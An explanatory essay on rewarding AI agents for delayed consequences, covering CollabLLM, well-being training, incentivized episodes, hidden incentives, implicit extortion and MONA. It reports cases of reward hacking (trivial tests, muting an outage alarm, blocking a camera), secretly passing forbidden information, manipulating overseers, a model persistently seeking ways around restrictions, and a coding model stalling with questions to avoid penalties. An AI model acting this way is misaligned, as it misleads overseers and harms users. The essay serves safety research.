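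In experiments on live users, adding a reward for later downloads and screenshots in the same session raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%. Both gains were small but statistically significant. However, the target was whether people came back, and people can regularly return to something that doesn't benefit them.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

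An assistant that immediately writes what a user asked for may score well on that reply and still waste the user's time, because a question about the intended readers would have avoided three rewrites. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score each reply by what happens in the rest of the conversation. After the assistant writes a reply m, a second language model plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. The reward is the average score over several possible continuations:

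reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + simulated future)]

R combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. For tasks with a known solution, success depends on that solution, so the assistant can't earn those points just by convincing the simulated user that the work is finished.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO and a version of DPO that keeps generating new conversations. They compared the results with the original model and with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions.

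| Task | Original model | With instructions | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Code (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Simulating up to three turns ahead generally worked better than scoring the immediate reply. CollabLLM trained with simulated users, but its gains extended to real people. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, it increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

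The simulated user reads everything the assistant writes, whereas the simulator in RLHS must not rely on the assistant's claims. Reading everything makes sense for predicting how a conversation will continue. But if simulated users are easier to please than real ones, training can exploit the difference, especially through the part of the reward that measures engagement.

Three more turns are also far too few to reach the outage. A simulation of a repair would have to cover 500 steps of work and traffic, and one run would seldom be enough because outages are rare. Comparing two repairs with 50 simulations each would take 50,000 steps. Wu and colleagues limit how far ahead they simulate because of the computation required.

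### Correcting the score later

A developer can also give a provisional score and correct it after learning more. For example, a quick repair could get 1 point when its tests pass and lose 10 if it causes an outage three months later. Commenters discussed this kind of correction under a 2022 essay by AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover.

The provisional score has already changed the policy before the correction arrives. Editing the score in a log does not undo that, so the developer has to train on the corrected example. Policy gradient methods normally learn from recent actions by the current policy, so older actions have to be reweighted. If the agent used to choose quick repairs half the time and now chooses them 90% of the time, an old quick repair must count 1.8 times as much and an old careful one only 0.2 times. When a correction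 concerns a whole episode, these weights multiply across hundreds of actions and can become extremely uneven.

It may be easier to correct the reward model, which can learn from patches written by any policy. After an outage, the developer changes the score of the patch that caused it, retrains the reward model, and uses it to score new patches. This can discourage similar patches, but the new scores are also forecasts and can be wrong about patches unlike any in the data.

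Corrections also have to be fairly complete. If engineers trace the same share of outages after each kind of repair, they must trace more than 62.5% for the preference to flip.

Pinterest's system shows how a company can make corrections practical. Its first version calculated a table of rewards in advance, so any change to their definition meant recalculating the whole table. Wang and colleagues replaced that version with one that stores users' actions in order and calculates rewards from them during training. This cut the time needed to try a new reward from about three weeks to two days.

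They needed to make such a change after adding a penalty for images that users opened and closed within one second. Overall results on the home page improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often. The penalty affected these users differently because they behaved differently when they opened an image, so the researchers lowered their limit to half a second. In a month-long test, meaningful sessions rose by 0.16% and the trend in returning users was positive for both groups. The change corrected the rule for future rewards rather than the score of each past action, and it was possible only because measurement continued after the first good results.

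Rewards that depend on later events also give an agent more to gain by influencing those events or the people who record them. For this reason, the MONA paper, which describes a method in which an overseer approves each action, warns against basing that approval on outcomes.

### Training on users' well-being

The most ambitious proposal is to reward an assistant for how well its users are doing weeks later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being, which users could choose for personal advice. They accept immediate preferences as a reasonable target for coding and summarising, but are concerned about conversations on relationships, habits and difficult decisions, where what people want to hear may differ from what helps them.

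Someone might repeatedly ask an assistant whether a romantic interest who seldom replies is just busy. Each comforting answer can be reasonable, yet over several weeks the answers can keep the person from looking honestly at the situation. Ratings of single answers would not penalise this. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking consenting users, days or weeks later, about regret, clarity or progress towards their goals. They would use the responses first to evaluate assistants and then, if the measures prove valid, to train them.

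The most immediate objection is the number of people a company would have to survey. To detect an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation in well-being, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it would need about 1,570 replies from users of each version. If one user in 20 answered, it would have to ask more than 31,000 people per version. The results would show only which version was better, not which answers had helped.

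Anderson and colleagues also propose signals that are easier to collect. One model could score single answers for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging people to consider another person's perspective. Another could predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Both signals stand in for the outcome, so an assistant could learn to produce them without helping anyone, just as the agent learned to suppress memory warnings. Anderson and colleagues say the scores for single answers would still need to be validated against outcomes that matter, which requires studies that follow users over time.

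Follow-up questions also raise privacy concerns, because a company would have to link intimate conversations to later information about people's lives. Anderson and colleagues want participation to be voluntary and data collection minimal. But if follow-ups are voluntary, people who stopped using the assistant after bad advice may be the least likely to answer. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar bias in short experiments, which include too many very active users and may miss inactive ones entirely.

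People also disagree about what well-being is. Some traditions equate it with pleasant feelings and others with living a good life, which can involve much discomfort. An assistant trained on one measure could push its users towards values they don't share. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and users could overrule it. They concede that default settings and labels would still steer people. When a user overrules the assistant, the company must also decide, when training the assistant, whether to treat that choice as a failure of the advice or as the user exercising a right to ignore it.

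## What happens when the harm falls in a later episode?

Suppose an episode is one day of work on a service, and the outage comes the day after the repair. The same agent is still in charge and loses the 10 points. But the repair's return includes no rewards after its own episode ends, so the outage has no weight in it at any value of γ. Training therefore favours the quick repair by 1 point.

The penalty enters training, but it lowers the return for the agent's actions on the second day. If the agent makes another repair that morning, the penalty from the first day's patch is the same whichever method it picks. The table shows the expected score for one day, given the repair from the day before.

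| Yesterday's repair | Quick repair today | Careful repair today |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Careful | +0.8 | −0.2 |

A quick repair always scores 1 point more than a careful one on the day it is made. But an agent that always makes quick repairs averages −0.8 points a day, compared with −0.2 for one that always makes careful repairs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the two players are the same agent on successive days.

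### Where an episode really ends

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, usually because they give a reward at the end of it. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about results. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update to the policy can respond to anything that happens after training ends. It can also be much shorter.

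The length of the incentivized episode depends on how the training process works, so choosing the intuitive episode doesn't determine it. In the repair example, the length can depend on one line of code, which controls whether the algorithm bootstraps past the end of the day or treats the end of the day as the end of the task.

Training pressure can cover a longer period than a developer might assume. In Carlsmith's example, training a language model favours computations at one token that help with later tokens, even though the model predicts one token at a time and someone might call each prediction an episode. Selection among agents can also extend the pressure. If 1,000 agents each played 100 games of StarCraft and the developers kept whichever did best in the last game, an agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even if the algorithm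 that updates each agent treated every game separately.

One commenter on the report called the concept confused and argued that some of what Carlsmith excludes by definition may only be rare. Carlsmith concedes that a precise definition is tricky, since pursuing a goal that reaches beyond the episode can sometimes earn more reward within it. For delayed harm, however, we only need to ask whether the outage can change any update that makes the repair more or less likely.

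### A game against a past self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods let effects in later episodes influence what an agent learns. They were worried about algorithms that improve their scores by changing their own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by learning more about its readers or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

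In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too hard or training is too short. The researchers therefore built very simple "unit tests" in which a learner should pursue any incentive that training reveals.

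In one of these tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one, which it can't see.

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. The two repairs have the same structure, with a gain of 1 and a later loss of 1.6. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which makes every step its own episode, and counted defection as passing their test. They wanted a learner with no reason to give up reward now for more later, because it would also have no reason to reshape its readers. Anyone worried about outages wants the opposite result, because the hidden incentive here is to be careful.

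Agents trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, passed the test and almost never showed an incentive to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and a small T, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the rewards were the same and each learner still had γ = 0.

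The researchers proposed two explanations and tested each separately. The first is that selection works over a longer period than the learner's own updates. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was more than 1. The second is that cooperation tends to coincide with good scores even if the algorithm evaluates only one step, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago as well. This would explain why population-based training revealed the incentive even at T = 1.

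Correlation was enough to affect Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. With γ = 0 and no outer loop, 10 of 30 runs learned to cooperate most of the time. In those runs, the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. In the runs that learned to defect, the estimates were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Without an initial bad memory of defecting, the agent always learned to defect. Once cooperation began, it could last through runs of 50,000 steps.

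Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) later proved that a learner of this kind cannot converge to a policy unless every action it takes is optimal given that policy. Constant cooperation fails this condition because defecting always earns the agent half a point more immediately. The theorem suggests that the cooperative runs had not converged, but a developer who stopped training at 50,000 steps would still have had a cooperative agent.

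### Moving the learner before the consequences arrive

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel in copies of the same environment and move to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the score of whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where up to 20% of choices were still cooperative. Context swapping also kept every Q-learning run from becoming mostly cooperative.

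It did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Population-based training, with 20 learners and selection every 10 steps, made it learn faster and predict more accurately. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so only fairly strong learners exploited the incentive.

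Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes when combined with population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this simulation because the copies of the site diverge, and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

These experiments are small. The agent in the dilemma has a single adjustable parameter, and the researchers designed the news site's audience to change. Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than direct updates in many cases. But the results show that developers can change what an agent learns about later consequences without changing its reward.

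Context swapping would remove the pressure a developer needs to discourage delayed harm. An agent that moves to a different service each morning experiences the outages that other agents' patches cause, but never those caused by its own patches.

A company could instead use selection deliberately. It could run several versions of an agent on separate services, count outages after three months and keep the version that caused the fewest. But it would get only four comparisons a year, and ordinary updates would continue to favour quick repairs between them.

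### Training across several episodes

Since 2020, researchers have begun to train language-model agents across episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give an agent up to three attempts at the same task. After each failed attempt the agent writes a reflection, which stays in its memory along with the record of the attempt. The return of an action in attempt n then includes the later attempts:

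Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σₘ₍ₘ>ₙ₎ δᵐ⁻ⁿ g₀⁽ᵐ⁾

Here g is the ordinary return within one attempt, and δ is a discount factor, set to 0.6, applied once per attempt. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised a small model's success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on WebShop.

A return of this form could include an outage in the next episode, but a weight of 0.6 would be slightly too low to make the agent choose the careful repair. The quick repair would be worth 1 − 0.6 × 1.8 = −0.08, and the careful one −0.12.

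The method also has two features that would hide the outage. Every attempt starts from the same initial state, so the damage doesn't carry over, although the agent's notes do. The attempts also stop as soon as one succeeds, so if success means passing the tests, a quick patch would end the sequence before the outage could happen. Jiang and colleagues designed the method to teach exploration, and these features suit that purpose. A version for delayed harm would have to keep the state of the service between attempts and continue after an apparent success.

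*MAGE* (2026) uses a similar return but rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. This could be a problem with outages, because if an outage lowers the score in the second episode, the recovery in the third counts as an improvement and cancels at least part of the penalty.

Memory can also produce behaviour that benefits later episodes even when training gives those episodes no weight. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) compared agents with memory on simple choice problems, trained with and without credit for rewards in later episodes. The agents without that credit still explored early and did about as well. Their early choices were close to random and became more consistent as they gained experience. Early exploration is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to value future rewards.

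Memory gives a software agent a way to limit the damage without preventing it. Suppose the agent records a quick patch in its notes, and the patch causes the servers to fail late the next day. Training on that second day can teach the agent to replace any quick patch it finds in its notes, because the chance to replace the patch and the outage fall in the same episode. But this training doesn't discourage the original patch, and it doesn't reward the agent for keeping honest notes unless the return for writing them includes the next day's results.

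### Retraining on what happens in use

When a company keeps training a deployed model, the environment no longer resets. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its coding model, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. In live tests, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

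A bad patch now stays in a real codebase, where it can fail. But if it causes an outage three months later, the company could already have released more than 400 newer versions of the agent. A complaint about the outage would reach whichever version was in use that day and would lower the reward for a session that had nothing to do with the patch. A quick patch also counts as an edit that persists until it breaks something.

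Fast retraining did help the company find problems that showed up quickly. The model once learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages from users, and are adapting the system to feedback that arrives less often but covers a complete result. That would lengthen the incentivized episode from about an hour to several hours.

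Companies may also create a training loop without meaning to. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes repeatedly fine-tuning models on outputs that users of the previous version had selected. Later models found much longer plans than the first ones. The researchers prove that this process amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody has written down, and warn that it could change future models in unexpected ways. Whether such a loop discourages late harm depends on when users select the outputs. If they choose patches that have survived for three months, outages count against quick repairs, but if they choose patches that passed the tests that day, each new model is trained on quick repairs regardless of the outages they cause later.

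### Punishing an agent until it complies

Other people can exploit an agent that learns only from consequences within its horizon. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes a pattern he calls implicit extortion. The extortionist makes no threat but does damage whenever the target fails to do what he wants, until the target learns to comply.

In Christiano's example, someone sends an agent a daily request for $100 and launches a cyberattack whenever it doesn't pay. Suppose an attack does $150 of damage and costs the attacker $500. Paying is cheaper than refusing, so the agent learns to pay. If it still experiments by refusing once in ten days, the attacker collects $900, spends $500 and keeps $400. More generally, extortion pays once the agent has learned to comply if

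(attacker's gain / agent's payment) × (damage to agent / cost of attack) > ε

where ε is the share of occasions on which the agent refuses. In the example, the left side is 1 × 0.3 and ε is 0.1. Teaching the agent to comply may be expensive at first, because it refuses more often. The attacker can get around this by starting with rewards, such as sending back $20 for every $10, and switching to punishment once paying has become a habit.

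Each payment is the right choice within its own episode, so better credit assignment within that episode doesn't help. The mistake is to become an agent that pays, since an attacker who expected no money would have no financial reason to attack. The harm comes later, as further demands from this attacker and from others who have noticed the payments. Christiano argues that this harm appears over a longer period than the one in which the agent adjusts its policy. An agent that plans with a learned model of the world is no safer if the model predicts only that refusing leads to trouble.

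The pattern may be hard to recognise. If an intruder floods a server every time the agent closes a certain security hole, the fix itself may seem, judging by the logs, to cause the outages, and the agent would learn to leave the hole open.

One commenter asked who the extortionists would be, since extortion seems to require the long-term planning that these agents lack. Christiano answered that they could be humans, AI systems trained to imitate humans, or agents whose own rewards or overseers encourage extortion. Another objection is that a learner can't tell extortion from trade, since a shop also withholds a hamburger from anyone who doesn't pay. Christiano's test is whether you benefit from being known as someone who pays. A customer benefits because shops will serve them, but a victim known to pay extortionists attracts more extortion. An agent can't apply this test by looking at a single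 episode.

Developers could also build resistance to extortion into the reward, for example by rewarding refusal. Christiano accepts that his argument largely stops applying when the reward provides this much of the resistance, but someone must then recognise extortion when it happens. He also doesn't consider the problem an existential risk, because anyone can use extortion and it need not favour one side. A commenter replied that it could favour harmful systems if they could plan further ahead than safe ones.

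Researchers have since observed a related dynamic between learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that adapt quickly within an episode can be extorted by agents that learn more slowly, through training. When both sides could extort each other, the pressure led to stable cooperation. The result is encouraging for a symmetrical game, but an attacker on the internet doesn't have to face the same pressure.

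### What longer episodes might teach

The obvious way to assign credit for a late harm is to lengthen the episode until it includes the harm. This makes training slow when the delay has to pass in real time. Carlsmith points out that developers don't have time to train a model to maximise a company's annual profit through many year-long trials.

Longer episodes may also affect what the agent wants. An agent that cares about results a month away has reason to plan for the whole month, including any plan to seize control of its own rewards that would pay off within that month. It might also come to care about results after the episode, and behave well in training only to protect its chance of pursuing them later. Carlsmith argues that no episode length directly rewards such a goal. Training on month-long episodes still gives a model no reason to care about the next century, and penalises it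 for sacrificing this month's reward.

Even so, he thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, so it already has more of the skills it would need if its goals shifted. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to pursue goals over a year is more likely to extend them indefinitely than one trained to pursue goals over five minutes.

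Short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals either. Carlsmith notes that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of getting it solved at any time, not just within the five minutes. Developers can test for this by offering the model a choice between reward now and more progress later toward the goal it seems to have, and they can train it not to choose the second option. The test is less reliable once a model understands that it is in training, because it can choose the immediate reward for strategic reasons.

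Safety work also creates pressure towards long-term goals. Carlsmith observes that a company that trains a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb wants it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Penalising an agent for outages three months away creates the same kind of pressure. Carlsmith thinks much useful work could instead come from systems that care only about the immediate judgement of a supervisor, who would consider the long-term effects.

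Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, gave a more optimistic forecast in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Speaking personally, Shah expected companies to run reinforcement learning over a week or perhaps a month at most, not over a year. Training of that length would most naturally produce an agent that seeks reward over that week or month, which is far from a goal that would motivate taking over the world. Shah didn't rule out that habits learned on short tasks could carry over to much longer ones. But if Shah is right, the same limit that makes ambitious goals less likely also means that training wouldn't penalize an agent for causing an outage three months later.

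The evidence from practice concerns persistence more than goals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. It often kept looking for a way around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, and OpenAI paused internal access. The company's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The model was apparently still pursuing its assigned task, so the case doesn't show that it had acquired any other goal. It also differed from earlier models in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the persistence to the longer horizon alone.

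OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, so forgetting caused some of the misalignment. Developers can correct that without shortening the task. To measure how episode length affects goals, developers would have to train otherwise identical models on episodes of different lengths, then offer each a choice between immediate reward and results after the episode ends.

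## Should the agent or its overseer do the looking ahead?

An agent can learn to avoid an outage 500 steps away if its developers train it on results over all 500 steps. The agent then has to discover for itself which actions lead to outages. Developers can instead train each action on its own score, which includes an overseer's forecast of the action's consequences. The overseer can be a person, a team or another AI model.

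The choice matters most when the agent can influence how people measure its results. Suppose that before it starts the repair, it can mute the alarm that records outages. Muting carries no penalty, and afterwards the agent loses no points for an outage, although customers still lose their service. Muting the alarm and applying the quick patch earns 1 point, while leaving the alarm on and making the careful repair earns −0.2. An agent trained on long-run results learns to mute the alarm because the return for that step includes the 1.2 extra points, and better credit assignment would only make it learn this sooner.

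### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this kind of plan multi-step reward hacking. The agent earns a high return from behaviour its designers don't want, and it needs at least two steps together to do so. Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. At each step, the agent maximises only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To train a language model this way, the researchers record ordinary runs, cut them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and apply the usual policy gradient update. This makes the incentivized episode one step long. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already works much like this when people rate single responses.

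An overseer who forecasts outages correctly gives the quick repair an approval of −1.8 and the careful one −0.2. Adding the point the quick repair earns brings the totals to −0.8 and −0.2, and the agent receives them immediately, without discounting or noise from 500 steps of other work. Even if the forecast is inaccurate, the careful repair scores higher as long as the overseer thinks the quick one raises the risk of an outage by more than 10 percentage points. The true increase is 16 points. Muting the alarm no longer earns anything by itself. If the overseer finds it even slightly worse than leaving the alarm alone, training discourages it, whether or not the overseer has guessed what it is for.

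Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that the agent has an incentive to control something if and only if arrows lead from its action through that thing to a reward that counts in training the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such arrows run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the immediate situation and the two rewards for the current step.

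The theorem describes the agent's incentives but does not guarantee its behaviour. The agent might still mute the alarm by accident, or out of a habit it picked up elsewhere in training. It still gains from talking the overseer into approving the current step.

A MONA agent can do better than its overseer. If the overseer's approval of an action equals the value of the situation that follows, assuming the overseer would choose every later action, the agent does at least as well as the overseer. For example, an overseer who picked repairs at random would average −0.5. If that overseer could forecast the outages that follow each repair, the agent would always choose the careful repair and average −0.2.

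### What happened in the experiments

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Both training methods used the same scores, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the code's later score.

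After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem that required sorting a list, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents had higher training scores, but their code did worse on high-quality tests they hadn't seen.

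It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, pointed out that trivial tests are still correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would have no reason to mark them down. Lindner, who helped develop MONA, replied that the rater probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions didn't ask for that. The team had not tried a rater that scored only correctness. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but the agent may have written better ones because the rater rewarded thoroughness. Lindner thinks such a rater is realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd.

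Another experiment used a small grid in which the agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The approval was the value function of a policy that pushes in one box, as intended.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the MONA team's released PPO data. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second.

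| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

MONA might have worked only by keeping the agent from discovering that it could block the camera. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked it. Under MONA, the agent unlearned this in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

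No developer has an ideal overseer, so learned approval is the more relevant test for software repair, but it has hardly been tried. The figures for it are the best from a set of very short training runs, mostly with one run per setting. The method may have kept the agent safe, or the approval may have been too weak to teach it anything. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

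### When the approval depends on outcomes

A third experiment, on simulated loan decisions, tested whether an agent would secretly pass forbidden information from one step to the next. Ordinary training taught it to do so, but MONA didn't. The researchers then had a model that was not being trained finish the task after the agent's first step, and they used the result as the approval. The agent learned to pass the forbidden information to that model. Training still covered only one step at a time, so a short horizon doesn't prevent multi-step hacking if the approval comes from outcomes.

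Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the repair.

| How the overseer forms the approval | In the repair example |
|---|---|
| Predicts finishing the task personally | Asks whether the patch would help an engineer who took over now |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Reviews the patch and estimates the risk of an outage |
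| Asks a stronger forecaster | Opens a prediction market on recorded outages |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality | Maintains the patched service for 500 steps |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Lets the agent maintain a simulated copy |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Waits three months and counts outages |

The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning again. The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. With the prediction market, a better forecast can make things worse. If the agent has muted the alarm, traders will correctly predict that nobody will record an outage, so the quick patch will get high approval.

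### Does this rule out feedback in hindsight?

RLHS deliberately brings outcomes into the feedback by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge. Farquhar and colleagues object to this approach and recommend foresight for advanced systems, along with other methods for failures within a single step.

MONA and RLHS mostly address different failures. Sycophancy can occur in a single step, because the flattering answer itself earns the high rating, so MONA doesn't prevent it. RLHS was designed for cases like this, where a rater approves of an answer before seeing its results. An overseer could therefore use RLHS to judge each step better while the agent still trains on one step at a time.

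The methods are also compatible when the agent can't manipulate the simulated outcome. In the shopping experiment, the assistant's words could change what the customer bought but not what the product could do. In the loan experiment, the model that finished the task read what the agent had written, so the agent could improve the result in a way nobody had approved. Running patched code under simulated heavy traffic and counting failed requests is closer to the shopping experiment, while counting a service's recorded outages is closer to the loan experiment if the agent controls the alarms.

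The main conflict is over long tasks. Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to the user's actions over time. If the simulation also includes the agent's own later actions, it becomes the fifth method in the table, and with a perfect simulator the agent would learn to mute the alarm. An imperfect simulator has an advantage here because the agent can't learn to exploit features missing from the simulation, so developers could deliberately leave the alarm out.

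Simulated outcomes may also be easier to judge than real ones. Lindner gives the example of a chemical that makes people approve of whatever the agent does. Someone who sees this in a simulation can still object because they haven't taken the chemical.

### The case against myopic training

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that one-step training has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. To reward a good move in the board game Go immediately, an overseer has to understand why it is good, while ordinary training requires only the game's result. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding it, but in one-step training the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

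Ngo also showed that any approval function M has an equivalent reward function for ordinary training:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation and a′ is an action available there. The subtracted term cancels any gain from moving to a situation where approval is easier to get, so the best policy is the same under both kinds of training. In both cases, the agent may do best by reasoning about distant consequences, because the overseer's approval depends on them. Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, agreed that myopic training doesn't necessarily make an agent think myopically.

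Ngo's last argument was that an overseer who looks ahead can be manipulated by what it imagines. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, is swayed by the imagined propaganda and approves. An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail may escape the manipulation, but Ngo doubted that such an overseer could train an agent to do anything as complex as building a rocket.

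Shah replied that somebody has to predict the consequences, since nobody can wait 100 years to score one action. Shah argued that by default this shouldn't be the agent, because developers can't trust it to choose actions according to the developers' idea of what is good. Ngo accepted that feedback on plans lasting years must include predictions, but wanted to use actual results where they arrive within weeks or months. They therefore disagree about cases such as an outage three months after the action, which a patient developer could wait for.

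Shah's main defence was that errors in approval do less damage than errors in a reward function. A small mistake in a reward function can make a disastrous plan score highest, but a small mistake in approval rarely leads to such a plan, because the overseer would have to approve its steps. Shah cited a boat-racing agent that went round in circles instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that people who watched an ordinary agent that closely could also notice the problem and correct the reward.

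Shah added that an overseer who gives approval has already done the credit assignment, and that turning the approval into an equivalent reward would make the agent do it again. Ngo had said that myopic training would look more competitive if long-term credit assignment proved to be a major bottleneck. It seems to be one for rare, late harm, because telling the two repairs apart by their total scores takes many episodes.

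Shah also suggested that an overseer could watch a whole run before approving its individual actions. Ngo objected that if the agent had misled the overseer by the end of the run, the overseer would approve every step that led there. The loan experiment supports Ngo's objection, because multi-step hacking came back once outcomes determined the approval.

Filan asked Lindner about the example of the novel in 2025. Lindner conceded that a manipulative policy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of such a plan usually look worse than ordinary work. Filan then imagined an agent that happens to make a slightly intoxicating chemical. The overseer foresees that the chemical will make them feel good and approve later, so they approve now. Training can then make the chemical a little stronger each time. Lindner gave no reason why this couldn't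 happen in Filan's scenario, and explained it as outcomes leaking into the approval.

Filan concluded that the most dangerous overseer is one who foresees a plan's high score but not the reason for it. In the repair example, this overseer predicts a quiet three months without noticing that the alarm is off. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the plan, and one who foresees both the score and how it comes about will reject it. Lindner thought the dangerous case was less likely than either of the other two.

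### What the overseer's limits cost

A MONA agent doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts before it proved brilliant. In software, an agent might find that keeping an extra log today lets it prevent failures next month by a method no engineer knows. Ordinary training could credit the log for preventing those failures, but an overseer who saw no use for the log wouldn't.

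The loss may be smaller than Move 37 suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it. Some openings that Go programs discovered also make sense to people who look about ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200. Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner expects overseers to do fairly well in general because, for instance, judging a research proposal is much easier than coming up with one.

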